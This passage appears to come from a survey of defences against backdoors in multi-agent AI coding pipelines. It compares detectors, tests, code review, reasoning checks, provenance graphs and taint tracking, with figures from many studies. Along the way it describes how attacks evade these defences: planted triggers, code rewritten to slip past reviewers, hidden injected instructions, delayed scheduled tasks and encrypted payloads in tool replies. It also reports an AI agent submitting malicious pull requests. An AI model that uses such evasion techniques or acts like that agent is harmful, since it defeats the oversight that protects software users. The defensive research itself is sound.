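ONION also often misses triggers that belong naturally in a request. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model misleading examples so that it wrote faulty programs for robots and image-analysis systems. The model inserted the fault when the request contained a particular ordinary word, and the fault took effect only when a chosen object appeared in front of the camera. ONION identified 2 of 20 poisoned prompts. The trigger words included colours such as "red" and "yellow", which do not stand out in a description of an image.

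A detector can look at the structure of a program instead of its tokens. In the invoice case, a detector that groups similar functions would pick out the XML function because it lacks a check that the other two share. One exception among three functions is weak evidence, but if 49 of 50 export functions had the check, the remaining one would deserve a closer look. A detector that compares the XML function with code in general would find nothing, because short functions that load and convert a record are common. Grouping would also fail if the designer had left the check out of half the exports, because neither version would be a clear majority.

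*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines another outlier method, which looks for poisoned examples in a model's training data. The method represents each example as a list of numbers from inside the model, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and flags the examples furthest out in that direction as suspicious. It relies on the poisoned examples having something in common, and a pipeline that writes one backdoored program produces no such group. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it can't be used on models that users can reach only from the outside.

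Even defences made for code models do not transfer reliably. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested several of them, including one that scores tokens by entropy (a measure of unpredictability), on "natural" backdoors rather than the injected ones they were designed for. Most did not work consistently across tasks and models.

A related approach compares the probabilities that a suspect model and a reference model give to the same output. An attacker's chosen tokens may stand out because the backdoored model is unusually sure of them. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive vehicles. The attacker's tokens got higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent, and the AUROC was only modestly above chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that harmful effects may appear late and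 mix with normal reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results.

They call the test preliminary, and it is only indirect evidence about backdoors in finished software, because the published curve combines all tasks and attack types, and the attacks on the coding agent aimed at destructive operations such as deleting a database. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a signal found in single answers will persist in a long pipeline.

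### Tests

To find a backdoor by running the program, a tester needs an input that triggers it and a way to tell that the result is wrong. Ordinary unit tests, which check a few chosen inputs against expected results, often lack the triggering input. The invoice program passes all four of its tests because none of them uses XML. A coverage tool, which reports the lines that no test has run, would reveal that gap. But the tester could close it by exporting a user's own invoice as XML, and the tests would then run every line without revealing the fault.

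Feng and colleagues' results show that passing tests can be weak evidence that code is safe. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, an attack on the coding agent succeeded in 88% of attempts. The agent still solved 76% of its programming tasks under attack, compared with 78% without the attack.

Adding random inputs helps only if the condition is reasonably common. Suppose that a program takes a 32-bit number as input and misbehaves for exactly one value. There are 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of a million random tests finds the right one is

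1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.023%. The tester would need almost 3 billion tests for an even chance. At a thousand tests a second, that takes more than a month.

A property test starts from a rule that should hold for all inputs and then tries many of them. For the invoice program, the rule is that no export may return an invoice that belongs to someone else:

```python
def test_owner_only():
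    for export in (export_csv, export_pdf, export_xml):
        with raises(PermissionError):
            export(alice, bobs_invoice_id)
```

The test requests an export of Bob's invoice as Alice in each format and checks that the program refuses. The program does not refuse in the third format, so the test finds the fault at once. This works because there are only three formats to try and because the tester took the rule from the specification. Against the 32-bit trigger, a property test would do no better than random testing, because it would still have to hit the one value that sets off the backdoor.

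*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes 208 attacks built on ten real software projects, including the web frameworks Django and Flask. All the attacks passed the projects' relevant tests. Each attack also came with a small program that exploits it and checks for a specific unauthorized result, and this program worked in every case. The researchers ensured both results by discarding candidates that failed either check. Even so, the attacks show that existing tests can miss a fault completely, and that a test can expose it clearly when its author knows what to look for.

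Testers who don't know what to look for can have two teams or models independently implement the same specification, then use a tool to run both versions on the same inputs and report any differences. If the first version grants Alice's request for Bob's XML invoice and the second refuses it, someone can check the specification to see which is right. Testers don't have to give the tool the rule in advance, but the tool will find this difference only if it tries that request.

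The versions must also be independent. If each has a 10% chance of leaving out the ownership check, independently of the other, both will leave it out in only 1% of cases. But if both coders receive the designer's document with its check for two formats, they will probably make the same omission, and comparing their versions will show no difference. *The End of Code Review* warns of a similar problem when one family of models both writes and reviews code, because it may miss the same flaws in review that it missed when writing.

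### Review of the change

Code review usually starts with the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can read the diff and explain what the new code does. In the invoice case, a model that sees only the new XML function might flag that it has no ownership check, but the model would need the rest of the program and the specification to determine whether that is a flaw.

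The same problem affected a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. Five Python developers with three to five years' experience reviewed 20 backdoored programs alongside the requests that had produced them, and flagged none. The backdoor was inside a function that the programs called but the developers could not see. When the researchers showed them all the code, the developers detected 65% of the programs, with an average checking time of 15.4 minutes. Their failure to flag any at first is therefore evidence more of what they could see than of their skill. The test included no harmless programs, so the developers' false positive rate is unknown. PBDT, an automatic detector for backdoors in Python code, caught only one of 20 samples.

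In a user study by Yan and colleagues, also from 2024, ten programmers completed a task with a poisoned coding assistant. Nine accepted at least one of its two malicious suggestions unchanged, and the tenth made small edits that left the vulnerabilities in place. Six of the ten had security experience. The researchers had not told the participants that the study was about insecure code, so the results reflect everyday habits rather than performance in a security audit.

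Language models did not do much better in that paper. When code had been rewritten to get past GPT-4, the model flagged it in 21 of 150 tests, or 14%. In a separate set of 30 rewritten vulnerabilities, Llama 3 detected one and Gemini Advanced detected five. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged harmless code that looked dangerous, including all 20 snippets that used `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, and 13 of 20 that decoded a harmless piece of text. But disguising code from GPT-4 generally required larger structural changes than disguising it from the scanners, which could leave more for an outlier detector to find.

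These models are now old, and newer reviewers can inspect the rest of a project as well as the change. Wang, Cheng and Xie tested three review tools, OpenCodeReview, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Code Review, in six combinations with different models. The tools detected 50–60% of the attacks when reviewing one pull request at a time. Current reviewers therefore miss a large share of working attacks, though the figures do not measure progress since 2024 because the attacks are different.

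Seeing more code did not always help the reviewers. When they received a long series of changes at once, including harmless ones, their detection rate fell to 16–22%. Detection also fell by 10–18 percentage points when a pull request combined part of an attack with a genuine improvement and its description plausibly explained both. The invoice design uses this kind of cover story when it describes XML as a format for accounting software.

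*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a reviewer can reject a malicious pull request over some other issue and leave the real flaw untouched. For example, a reviewer of the XML export might complain that it doesn't handle nonexistent invoice numbers. A study that counts only rejections would record a success, but fixing that problem would not protect anyone's invoices. The paper therefore introduces a test set of 89 malicious and 50 harmless pull requests that also records which vulnerability the reviewer should find and what evidence in the project establishes it, some of which can be in code that the pull request didn't change.

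### Review against the specification

The invoice fault is much easier to see when the reviewer also has the sentence in the specification that says users may export only their own invoices. The reviewer can then check where the program enforces this rule for each export. If nothing enforces it for XML, in the function or anywhere on the path to it, the code contradicts the specification, and the reviewer no longer has to decide whether the code looks malicious.

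*SGCR* (2025) describes a way to build such reviews into a company's work. The company writes down its coding standards, security requirements and business rules, and the system checks code against them. A second process lets the language model look for problems that the written rules do not cover. This division is sensible because no specification covers everything, but the first process still depends on the quality of the rules.

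In a pipeline, it also matters who wrote those rules. The XML function satisfies the designer's document, so the reviewer needs to compare the function with the company's original requirement. If that requirement doesn't specify who may export an invoice, even a perfect comparison would find no contradiction.

### Datadog's screening of pull requests

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses language models to look for malicious intent in its own code. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Its system, BewAIre, reads each diff together with information about the author and the project, classifies the change as harmless or malicious, and gives its reasons when it raises an alarm.

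Datadog reports an accuracy of more than 99.3% and a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5% on a test set of hundreds of pull requests that it assembled and labelled itself. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes flagged and the share of harmless changes passed. If nearly all the harmless changes passed, 93.5% means that the system flagged about 87% of the malicious ones. That is a good result, but much less impressive than 99.3%, which mostly reflects the large number of harmless changes.

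Datadog also reports a false positive rate of 0.03%, down from over 10% in early prototypes. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that would be about three false alarms instead of a thousand. Lamb and colleagues do not say how many changes the figure is based on, but it must be more than a few hundred, because one false alarm among 900 harmless changes would already be 0.11%. Datadog offers the system to its customers, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and it does not report an outside evaluation.

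*From single pull requests to full software packages*, a follow-up by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a second stage for changes that the first stage flags as suspicious. In this stage, a stronger model can open other files, look through earlier changes and check the author's history. On 690 test diffs, this raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. Total errors fell from 18 to one, so the number of missed attacks apparently stayed at one, because the second stage never sees a change that the first stage has passed.

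The system has caught real attacks. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports malicious contributions to Datadog's open-source projects by an AI agent. One of the agent's pull requests had a file name that hid a command to download and run outside code. Like the other real attacks that Datadog describes in detail, this was openly malicious once somebody decoded it. The test set also includes simulated attacks that quietly widen a user's permissions, which are closer to the invoice fault, but Datadog gives no separate detection rate for them.

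## The view that agents should check one another

Some pipelines, such as ChatDev and AgentVerse, send the user's request to the whole team, so a reviewer or tester can check the finished code against it without any outside tool. Agents can also object while the work is under way, when adding the check missing from the invoice export would take one line.

Several agents should also miss fewer backdoors than one. *The End of Code Review* recommends running multiple independent agents, possibly with different models and prompts, and accepting a change only when they agree. This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes.

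### When three checks are better than one

Suppose that each of three checkers misses 30% of backdoors, and that an objection from any of them stops the change. A backdoor gets through only if all three miss it. The probability is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

If the errors are independent, B is no more likely to miss a backdoor that A missed than any other, and the same goes for C. All three factors are then 0.3, and the team misses 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of backdoors. If the checkers all fail on the same cases, the second and third factors are 1, and the team misses 30%, just as a single checker would. A company can't work out which situation it is in from separate miss rates for A, B and C, so it has to record which backdoors each checker missed.

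Shared context can push a team towards the higher figure even if its models are very different. Suppose that 20% of backdoors rest on a false statement in the design document, which every reviewer reads and believes. Each reviewer also misses 12.5% of the remaining backdoors, independently of the others. Each still misses 30% overall, but the three together miss 20.2%. Adding more reviewers who read the same document cannot bring the team's miss rate below 20%.

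The results also depend on how the team combines the checkers' verdicts. If two of the three checkers must object before the team stops a change, the team misses 21.6% of backdoors even when the checkers' errors are fully independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that choosing the answer most agents agree on can discard a correct minority. Letting a single objection stop the change avoids this but produces more false alarms. Three independent checkers that each flag 5% of harmless changes would together flag 14.3%.

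### How much the errors of AI reviewers overlap

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 1,088 sets of changes to open-source libraries. Each set contained a planted bug and was paired with a hidden program that could exploit it. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 10.9%, and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%. If their errors had been independent, one or two bugs would have got past all three reviewers, but 28 did. This was still far fewer than the 100 missed by the best single reviewer. Adding a reviewer from a second vendor also helped less than independence would predict. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the bugs, but only about two thirds of those that a Claude reviewer had missed.

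Models also overlap in the accidental flaws they miss. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities and the weakest found 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some flaws may be hard for every reviewer, which would produce an overlap even between models with nothing else in common.

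*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) gives more encouraging results for mixed teams. Codex reviewers were good at spotting code that exposed too much data but missed faults in logins and cookies, while Claude reviewers had roughly the opposite strengths. Together, one reviewer of each kind caught all 199 test cases. However, the paper identified the two blind spots from these same cases, so the pair might do less well on new ones.

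*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. This is a reason for caution about choosing the best model from each company. The study measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would miss the same backdoors.

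Repeated review by the same agents is weaker still. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams with a coder and a panel of reviewers reduced vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But once the reviewers had approved a program for release, they tended to overlook vulnerabilities that the coder reintroduced in later rounds. A fresh reviewer is therefore better than another round of review by agents that have already approved the code.

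A planned second review may also fail to happen. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) found in a synthetic test that a system could count a cancelled review as completed. It proposes requiring a system to show that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable answer and came from a different provider, none of which a pipeline can show if it records only "review finished".

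### Adding a reviewer, a tester and a security agent

Bowers and colleagues measured what each additional agent contributes. They compared three line-ups:

- a coder working alone
- a coder and a tester, which writes tests and runs the program against them
- a coder, a reviewer and a tester, where the reviewer must approve the code before the tester receives it.

Each line-up attempted the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a standard test set. The attack inserted the password-stealing function after the coder had finished, either once or every time the coder produced new code. The attack succeeded if the function remained in the team's final output. The table gives averages over three runs. Accuracy and the number of calls to the model were measured without an attack.

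| Line-up | Model | Accuracy | Model calls | Attack success, inserted once | Attack success, inserted every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 164 | 100% | 100% |
| Coder | Mistral 7B | 30.7% | 164 | 100% | 100% |
| Coder | Code Llama 7B | 22.2% | 383 | 100% | 100% |
| Coder, tester | GPT-4.1-mini | 95.9% | 347 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Coder, tester | Mistral 7B | 30.1% | 572 | 27.4% | 100% |
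| Coder, tester | Code Llama 7B | 23.0% | 1,334 | 24.4% | 100% |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 529 | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | Mistral 7B | 32.1% | 741 | 21.5% | 95.1% |
| Coder, reviewer, tester | Code Llama 7B | 24.8% | 1,726 | 19.7% | 95.7% |

The tester seems to have helped mostly by accident. A weak model's first program usually fails its tests, so the coder writes a new one, and the inserted function disappears with the old version. GPT-4.1-mini's first program usually passes, so the function stays in. This would explain why the one-time attack worked much better against the team with the more capable model.

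The reviewer made a real difference with GPT-4.1-mini, even though its instructions were to check only whether the code was correct. With the two smaller models, it hardly ever stopped the repeated attack. The extra agents had no clear effect on accuracy but added to the cost. The full GPT-4.1-mini team made 529 calls without an attack and 1,153 under the repeated attack, most likely because the reviewer kept sending the code back.

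Bowers and colleagues then added a security-analysis agent to the end of the coder-tester line-up and told it to look only for security flaws. The extra agent added one call per problem, so the GPT-4.1-mini team used about 511 calls, slightly fewer than the team with a reviewer. Attack success fell to 0% with GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral, and to 63% with Code Llama. The agent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean programs with the first two models, but 27% with Code Llama.

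Mistral let 95% of the repeated attacks through as a general reviewer but stopped them all as a security agent. The two agents were also at different points in the pipeline, but the comparison suggests that clear instructions can matter as much as a better model. This fits the earlier finding that defensive prompts make agents less likely to write malicious code.

Some altered versions of the function still got past the security agent. The most successful version for each model passed in 72% of cases with GPT-4.1-mini, 87% with Mistral and 88% with Code Llama. A low pass rate for one form of an attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent will catch other forms.

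The test was also easy, because every solution was a single short function and the inserted code was openly malicious. The security agent checked only the final output, so the experiment did not test the main advantage claimed for a team, that an agent can compare the code with the request.

### Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

Agents can also inspect one another's reasoning. The idea is that a backdoored model has learned a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. If the model has to write out its reasoning, the steps may lead to the correct answer while the last line still gives the attacker's.

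*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to check a single model. The user shows the model a worked example and asks it to reason in the same way. The method raises an alarm if the new answer differs from the model's original answer, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or special rule. The worked example is important, since merely asking models to explain their decisions caught only about 30% of triggered inputs.

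Fan and Li (2025), in *PeerGuard*, have agents check each other's reasoning. Two agents answer the same question separately, using a reasoning template. Each then reads the other's response and looks for a contradiction between the reasoning steps and the answer. Both can then revise their answers. In one example, the agents are asked what force keeps the planets in orbit. A backdoored agent reasons correctly that it is gravity but then chooses "electrical", and the other agent points out the contradiction.

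Fan and Li tested PeerGuard with GPT-4o and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and academic subjects. The trigger was a fixed, meaningless token that made the agent choose option C. PeerGuard detected 77–97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 9% of clean ones. It worked about as well when both agents had the backdoor, because the trigger changed their answers but not their ability to check each other. PeerGuard might work less well if an agent's hidden instructions also covered its reviews of other agents.

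*GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the check earlier, to training data. Some code generators receive step-by-step plans from a separate, smaller model, and an attacker can poison that model's training data so that it writes harmful plans. GUARD uses two agents to clean the data before training. A judge checks whether each plan solves its problem and meets all the stated requirements, and looks for unusual formatting or other possible triggers. If a plan seems suspicious, a repair agent finds three similar problems whose plans passed the check and uses those plans as examples for writing a new one.

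With 6% of the training data poisoned, GUARD reduced the attack success rate from 81% to 19% on one test set and from 73% to 36% on another. The samples were probably very small, since these percentages match falls from 17 to 4 cases out of 21 and from 16 to 8 out of 22. If those counts are right, the next-best defence was only one case behind on the second set. Jin and colleagues measured the model after retraining and did not report the judge's true and false positive rates.

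### Newer tests of the reasoning checks

Two studies from 2026 tested PeerGuard and Chain-of-Scrutiny on newer models and less obvious backdoors. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about code and a backdoor that made models give plausible reasons for the attacker's answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded under each defence.

| Model | No defence | Chain-of-Scrutiny | PeerGuard |
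|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 82% | 99% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 66% | 98% |

Chain-of-Scrutiny worked very well on Claude Sonnet 5, but most attacks still succeeded on four of the other models. PeerGuard reduced the attack success rate by at most about 20 percentage points, and attacks on three models succeeded more often with it than without it. These figures measure attack success, so they can't be converted directly into detection rates.

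*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* reports that, on GPT-5.4, PeerGuard missed 40–80% of backdoored instructions, depending on the task, and Chain-of-Scrutiny missed 60–80%. These rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests only five trials per task, so they are rough estimates. In the two code-writing tasks, the attack still succeeded in 50–66% of cases under PeerGuard and 40–65% under Chain-of-Scrutiny.

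PeerGuard's original detection rates therefore seem to depend on the kind of backdoor. A fixed token that forces option C creates an obvious contradiction, but there may be no contradiction to detect when the model can justify the attacker's answer.

### When the assumption is wrong

A reasoning check can fail even if nobody has tried to deceive it. Suppose the coder in the invoice case reasons as follows:

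1. The design says that XML exports are for accounting software.
2. An earlier part of the program has already checked that the user owns the invoice.
3. The XML function therefore only has to load the invoice and convert it.

The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, and the code matches the conclusion, but the second assumption is false. An agent that checks only whether the reasoning supports the code will correctly find no contradiction, so it will approve the backdoor.

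ReAgent, a defence described in *LLM agents security duality* (2026), would probably have the same difficulty. It looks for mismatches between an agent's actions and its reasoning, and this coder's actions match its reasoning. The result is the same whether the coder made an honest mistake or an attacker planted the false assumption in the design.

Other agents may share the mistake. The designer may expect the coder to add ownership checks, while the coder expects an earlier part of the program to do it and the reviewer trusts the design. Each agent's reasoning is consistent, but none of them has checked that the protection exists.

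The requirements check by GUARD's judge is more useful here, because a consistent plan can still omit a requirement. But the judge would need the company's original rule, not just the designer's document. *The Specification as Quality Gate* likewise argues that review needs a standard from outside the models.

A reviewer could also ask the coder to point to the line that performs the earlier ownership check. If the coder can't, the reviewer has found the false assumption that examining the reasoning alone would miss.

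## The view that the whole run must be watched

A reviewer can find that the XML export has no ownership check without knowing why. The cause may be the design document, a web page the designer read, or a tool's reply to the coder. When harm arises from several steps that each look reasonable, the evidence is in how the steps connect. On this view, a detector should link the agents' messages, tool calls and file changes with the events that the operating system records.

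*HARDE* (2026) describes a case where access to the whole run helped a monitor catch an attack. A user asked an agent to upload new files to GitHub, but an instruction planted in a project file led the agent to propose inviting an unauthorized collaborator. Inviting collaborators is normal, so a rule that checks each action separately could have allowed it. The monitor traced the proposal to the file, found no basis for it in the user's request and blocked it. The agent then finished the upload.

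Combining layers of evidence also helps to find backdoors in finished code. Lily, a tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, locates the code responsible for a backdoor by linking the text of a code change to the program's behaviour under fuzzing (running it on many automatically generated inputs). The researchers think Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, including one on the programming language PHP. However, Lily does not examine the conversation that produced a change, so its results support combining evidence more than they support watching agents.

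### Connecting messages to system events

*AgentSight* (2025) points out that tools that record an agent's messages miss what other programs do as a result, while tools that record system activity don't show what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSpy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script. The agent's log may contain only that command, but a system monitor also records the files the script deletes and the machines it contacts.

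Investigators can organize system records as a provenance graph. *Minos* (2026) defines the nodes as things such as processes and files, and the edges as causal dependencies between them, such as one process starting another. An investigator who finds a suspicious file can follow the edges back to the process that wrote it, and then to whatever that process had read.

Connecting the graph to a particular message is harder. AgentSight tries to do this by checking which process started which, how close together events happened and whether their text matches. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its test, an agent followed a malicious request and scheduled a task for later. The computer's scheduler ran the task after the agent had exited, and the task opened a remote-control connection. The agent had not started the scheduler, and too much time had passed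 to match the events by their timing.

AgentLoupe instead gives each exchange with the model a label, which it stores in the operating system's kernel. When the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, as does any program that later opens or runs it. AgentLoupe used these labels to trace the remote-control connection to the original request. It also worked when one session planted an instruction in an AGENTS.md file and a later session obeyed it, which resembles NVIDIA's demonstration. Tasks took 4.5–8% longer with AgentLoupe running. Bao and colleagues tested only these two attacks and have not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

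In the invoice case, such labels could show which exchange produced the XML file and that the coder had opened the design document beforehand. That would help an investigator who already suspected the file, but it would not raise an alarm, because all of these events are normal. AgentSpy has a similar limit, because it raises an alert only when an action crosses a boundary. It raised none when a script added a malicious address to a project's Git settings, because the agent never sent any code there. Writing the XML function also crosses no boundary, and the harm begins when a customer uses the function, long after the run has ended.

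### Taint tracking

Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, and follows the mark through the system. If marked data reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, such as sending an email or running code, the tracker raises an alarm or blocks the operation. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value exactly. If the program calculates `b` from `a`, and `a` carries the mark, `b` gets it too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea behind taint tracking to 1970s work on information flow and describes several recent systems that apply it to agents.

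Language models make this harder because they rewrite what they read. Suppose the designer in the invoice case had found a web page claiming that XML exports need no ownership check. The designer might repeat the claim in different words, which *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls explicit content propagation. The coder might then leave out the check, so the page would affect the code without any of its text appearing there. The paper calls this implicit control influence. An agent might also store the claim in its memory and use it in another project a week later, which the paper calls asynchronous provenance reuse.

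NeuroTaint analyses a run after it has finished. It compares each sink's input with the text of the earlier sources, looking for exact copies, shared fragments and similar meaning. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves the marks with anything the agent stores in memory.

The question about a neutral source is the most useful part for the invoice case, because a missing line leaves no text to match. If the coder would have included the check without the web page, the page is the likely cause of the omission. But the answer is only a language model's judgement, and Cai, Wen and Tang warn against reading its stated confidence as a calibrated probability.

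They tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content influenced a sink, and NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows. It also raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was therefore 187 out of 203, or 92.1%. Its recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, was 93.5%. F1 combines the two in a single score:

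F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 92.8%, compared with 52.2% for FIDES, an earlier system that relies on known paths between tools. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that paraphrasing or storage had changed too much to recognize. Most of its false alarms came from output that covered the same topic as the source or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. NeuroTaint's researchers wrote the test scenarios, so an independent test could produce different results.

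A flow from an untrusted source does not prove an attack. Coders have to use library documentation, bug reports and other people's code, so nearly every file in a project depends on something from outside. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem over-tainting. Cai, Wen and Tang had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review NeuroTaint's alarms. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight real flows.

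Taint tracking also needs an untrusted source to start from. If the designer runs on a backdoored model, the bad decision comes from an agent the company trusts, and there may be no outside text to trace.

### AScope

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines agent messages with system events and checks the result for several kinds of violation. In one test scenario, an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and passes them to a planning agent. The planner has a third agent write a script, and a fourth agent then runs commands that read a private key and send it to an outside address.

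AScope first collects the agents' messages and tool calls from the application's logs, and process, file and network events from the operating system. It then aligns the two by time and puts them in one graph. Each event has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "process reads file", along with a time and a layer. Because the alignment uses time, delayed effects like the scheduled task in Bao and colleagues' test may be difficult to link.

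Next, a language model marks sensitive items in the records, such as passwords and keys. AScope gives each event a risk score, which is higher if the event involves sensitive items, a risky operation or an untrusted destination. It then reconstructs the chains of events that led to each end point and scores every chain as

chain score = sum of γ^(time from the event to the end of the chain) × the event's risk score,

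where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes earlier events count less. If γ were 0.9 per step, an event ten steps before the end would keep about 35% of its weight.

Finally, a supervising language model checks the highest-scoring chains against three policies. The data-flow policy forbids sending sensitive information to untrusted destinations. The control-flow policy prohibits an agent or process from gaining permissions it should not have. The intent policy requires the actions to fit the task the user approved. In the private-key scenario, the script conflicts with the user's intent, and sending the key breaks the data-flow policy.

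Cai, Wei and colleagues tested AScope on ten multi-agent attack scenarios with records from both layers. People had marked the nodes (such as agents, processes and files) and the complete paths that belonged to each attack.

| | Nodes | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an attack | 72 | 23 |
| Correctly found | 55 | 13 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Recall | 76.4% | 56.5% |
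| F1 | 85.3% | 66.7% |

The gap between the two F1 scores shows that AScope is better at finding the things involved in an attack than at reconstructing how the attack moved between them. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because AScope sometimes merges paths that meet at the same node, and merged paths don't count as exact matches. AScope found at least one path in each of the ten scenarios but found all the paths in only one. That is enough to raise an alarm, but an investigator who wants to know every way the attacker got in would still have to search for the other paths.

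The experiment also supports the main argument for watching the whole run, since connecting the events mattered much more than having a model judge them at the end. When the researchers gave a language model the raw logs and the same policies, but no graph, the F1 score for nodes fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. Removing the supervising model's final analysis lowered it only to 78.3%.

All ten scenarios contained attacks, so they don't measure how often AScope would flag a harmless run. A separate test used 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt injection tests. These runs include no operating system records. AScope caught 284 of 288 successful attacks but wrongly flagged 22.7% of the other runs. AlignmentCheck, an existing detector, caught the same number and wrongly flagged 9.8%. Cai, Wei and colleagues explain that without those records, AScope had trouble telling failed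 injections from successful ones.

A scenario with about 2,000 log entries took between 52 seconds and more than three minutes to process, depending on the model. A company could limit this time by checking only selected points in a run, as *BRA-Audit* (2026) proposes. Its auditor examines a message or result together with what has happened since the last check. If that point passes, the next check starts from there.

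AScope would probably miss the invoice backdoor. The run sends no sensitive data outside, and no agent gains extra permissions. Writing the faulty XML function would also score no higher than writing a correct one, so its chain might never reach the supervising model. If it did, the intent policy could catch the fault. But AScope derives the approved task from the user's request and the agents' declared plan, and the designer's plan has the same gap as the code. AScope lets the company avoid this problem by supplying its own statement of what the program must do.

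### How early an alarm can come

Some attacks do their damage as soon as the agents finish, so a detector has to raise the alarm while someone can still stop the run. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how much warning a detector can give. They built a new version of Collaborative Shadows, a distributed attack that hides its pieces in the agents' tools. The tools added encrypted text to their normal replies, and a program outside the team assembled the payload after the run.

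The study covered five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. One set of tools searched a database, and the other supplied weather, news and geographic information. The agents did not write software, so the study is only indirect evidence about semantic backdoors in code.

Of the 2,082 runs, 981 contained pieces of the payload and 1,101 contained none. The complete payload was assembled and ran in 428 of the 981. The main detector was a classifier that used statistics such as the randomness of the characters, calculated from all the steps so far. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left. The average run had 14 steps, so the alarm usually came almost immediately. Because there was nothing to detect until the first piece appeared, the alarm rarely came before then.

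The classifier also flagged 1.1% of the runs without any pieces and 27.6% of all the runs in which no payload ran, which implies that it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. A security team would probably want to know about failed attacks too, so 1.1% is the better estimate of the false alarm rate.

However, the classifier did not need the whole run to achieve this. Fernandez Arias and colleagues compared it with a detector that received only the current step. They also made a second version of the recorded runs, with ordinary English words in place of the encrypted text. The table shows the share of successful attacks each detector flagged at a target false positive rate of 1% on runs without pieces.

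| Hidden text | Detector can use text length | Current step only | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 100% | 99.3% |
| Encrypted | No | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary words | No | 30.4% | 44.4% |

Encrypted text looks so different from a normal tool reply that one step is usually enough to detect it. Earlier steps helped most when the text looked ordinary and the detector could not use its length, but it still missed more than half of those attacks. Using all the steps improved detection for all five models with the database, but worsened it for four of them with the other tools. The high detection rate is therefore weak evidence for watching the whole run, because the classifier mostly recognized conspicuous text rather than how the pieces fitted together.

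Detectors that looked for bad behaviour did much worse, because the agents had behaved normally at every step. The researchers gave two small language models the text of each run and asked whether it was safe, without any training examples. Qwen2.5-7B found only 1.2% of the attacks. Llama 3.2-3B found 56.3%, but fewer than one in five of its alarms were correct. AgentDoG, a safety model trained on records of agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs, safe or not. Both small models are from 2024, and current large models might do better.

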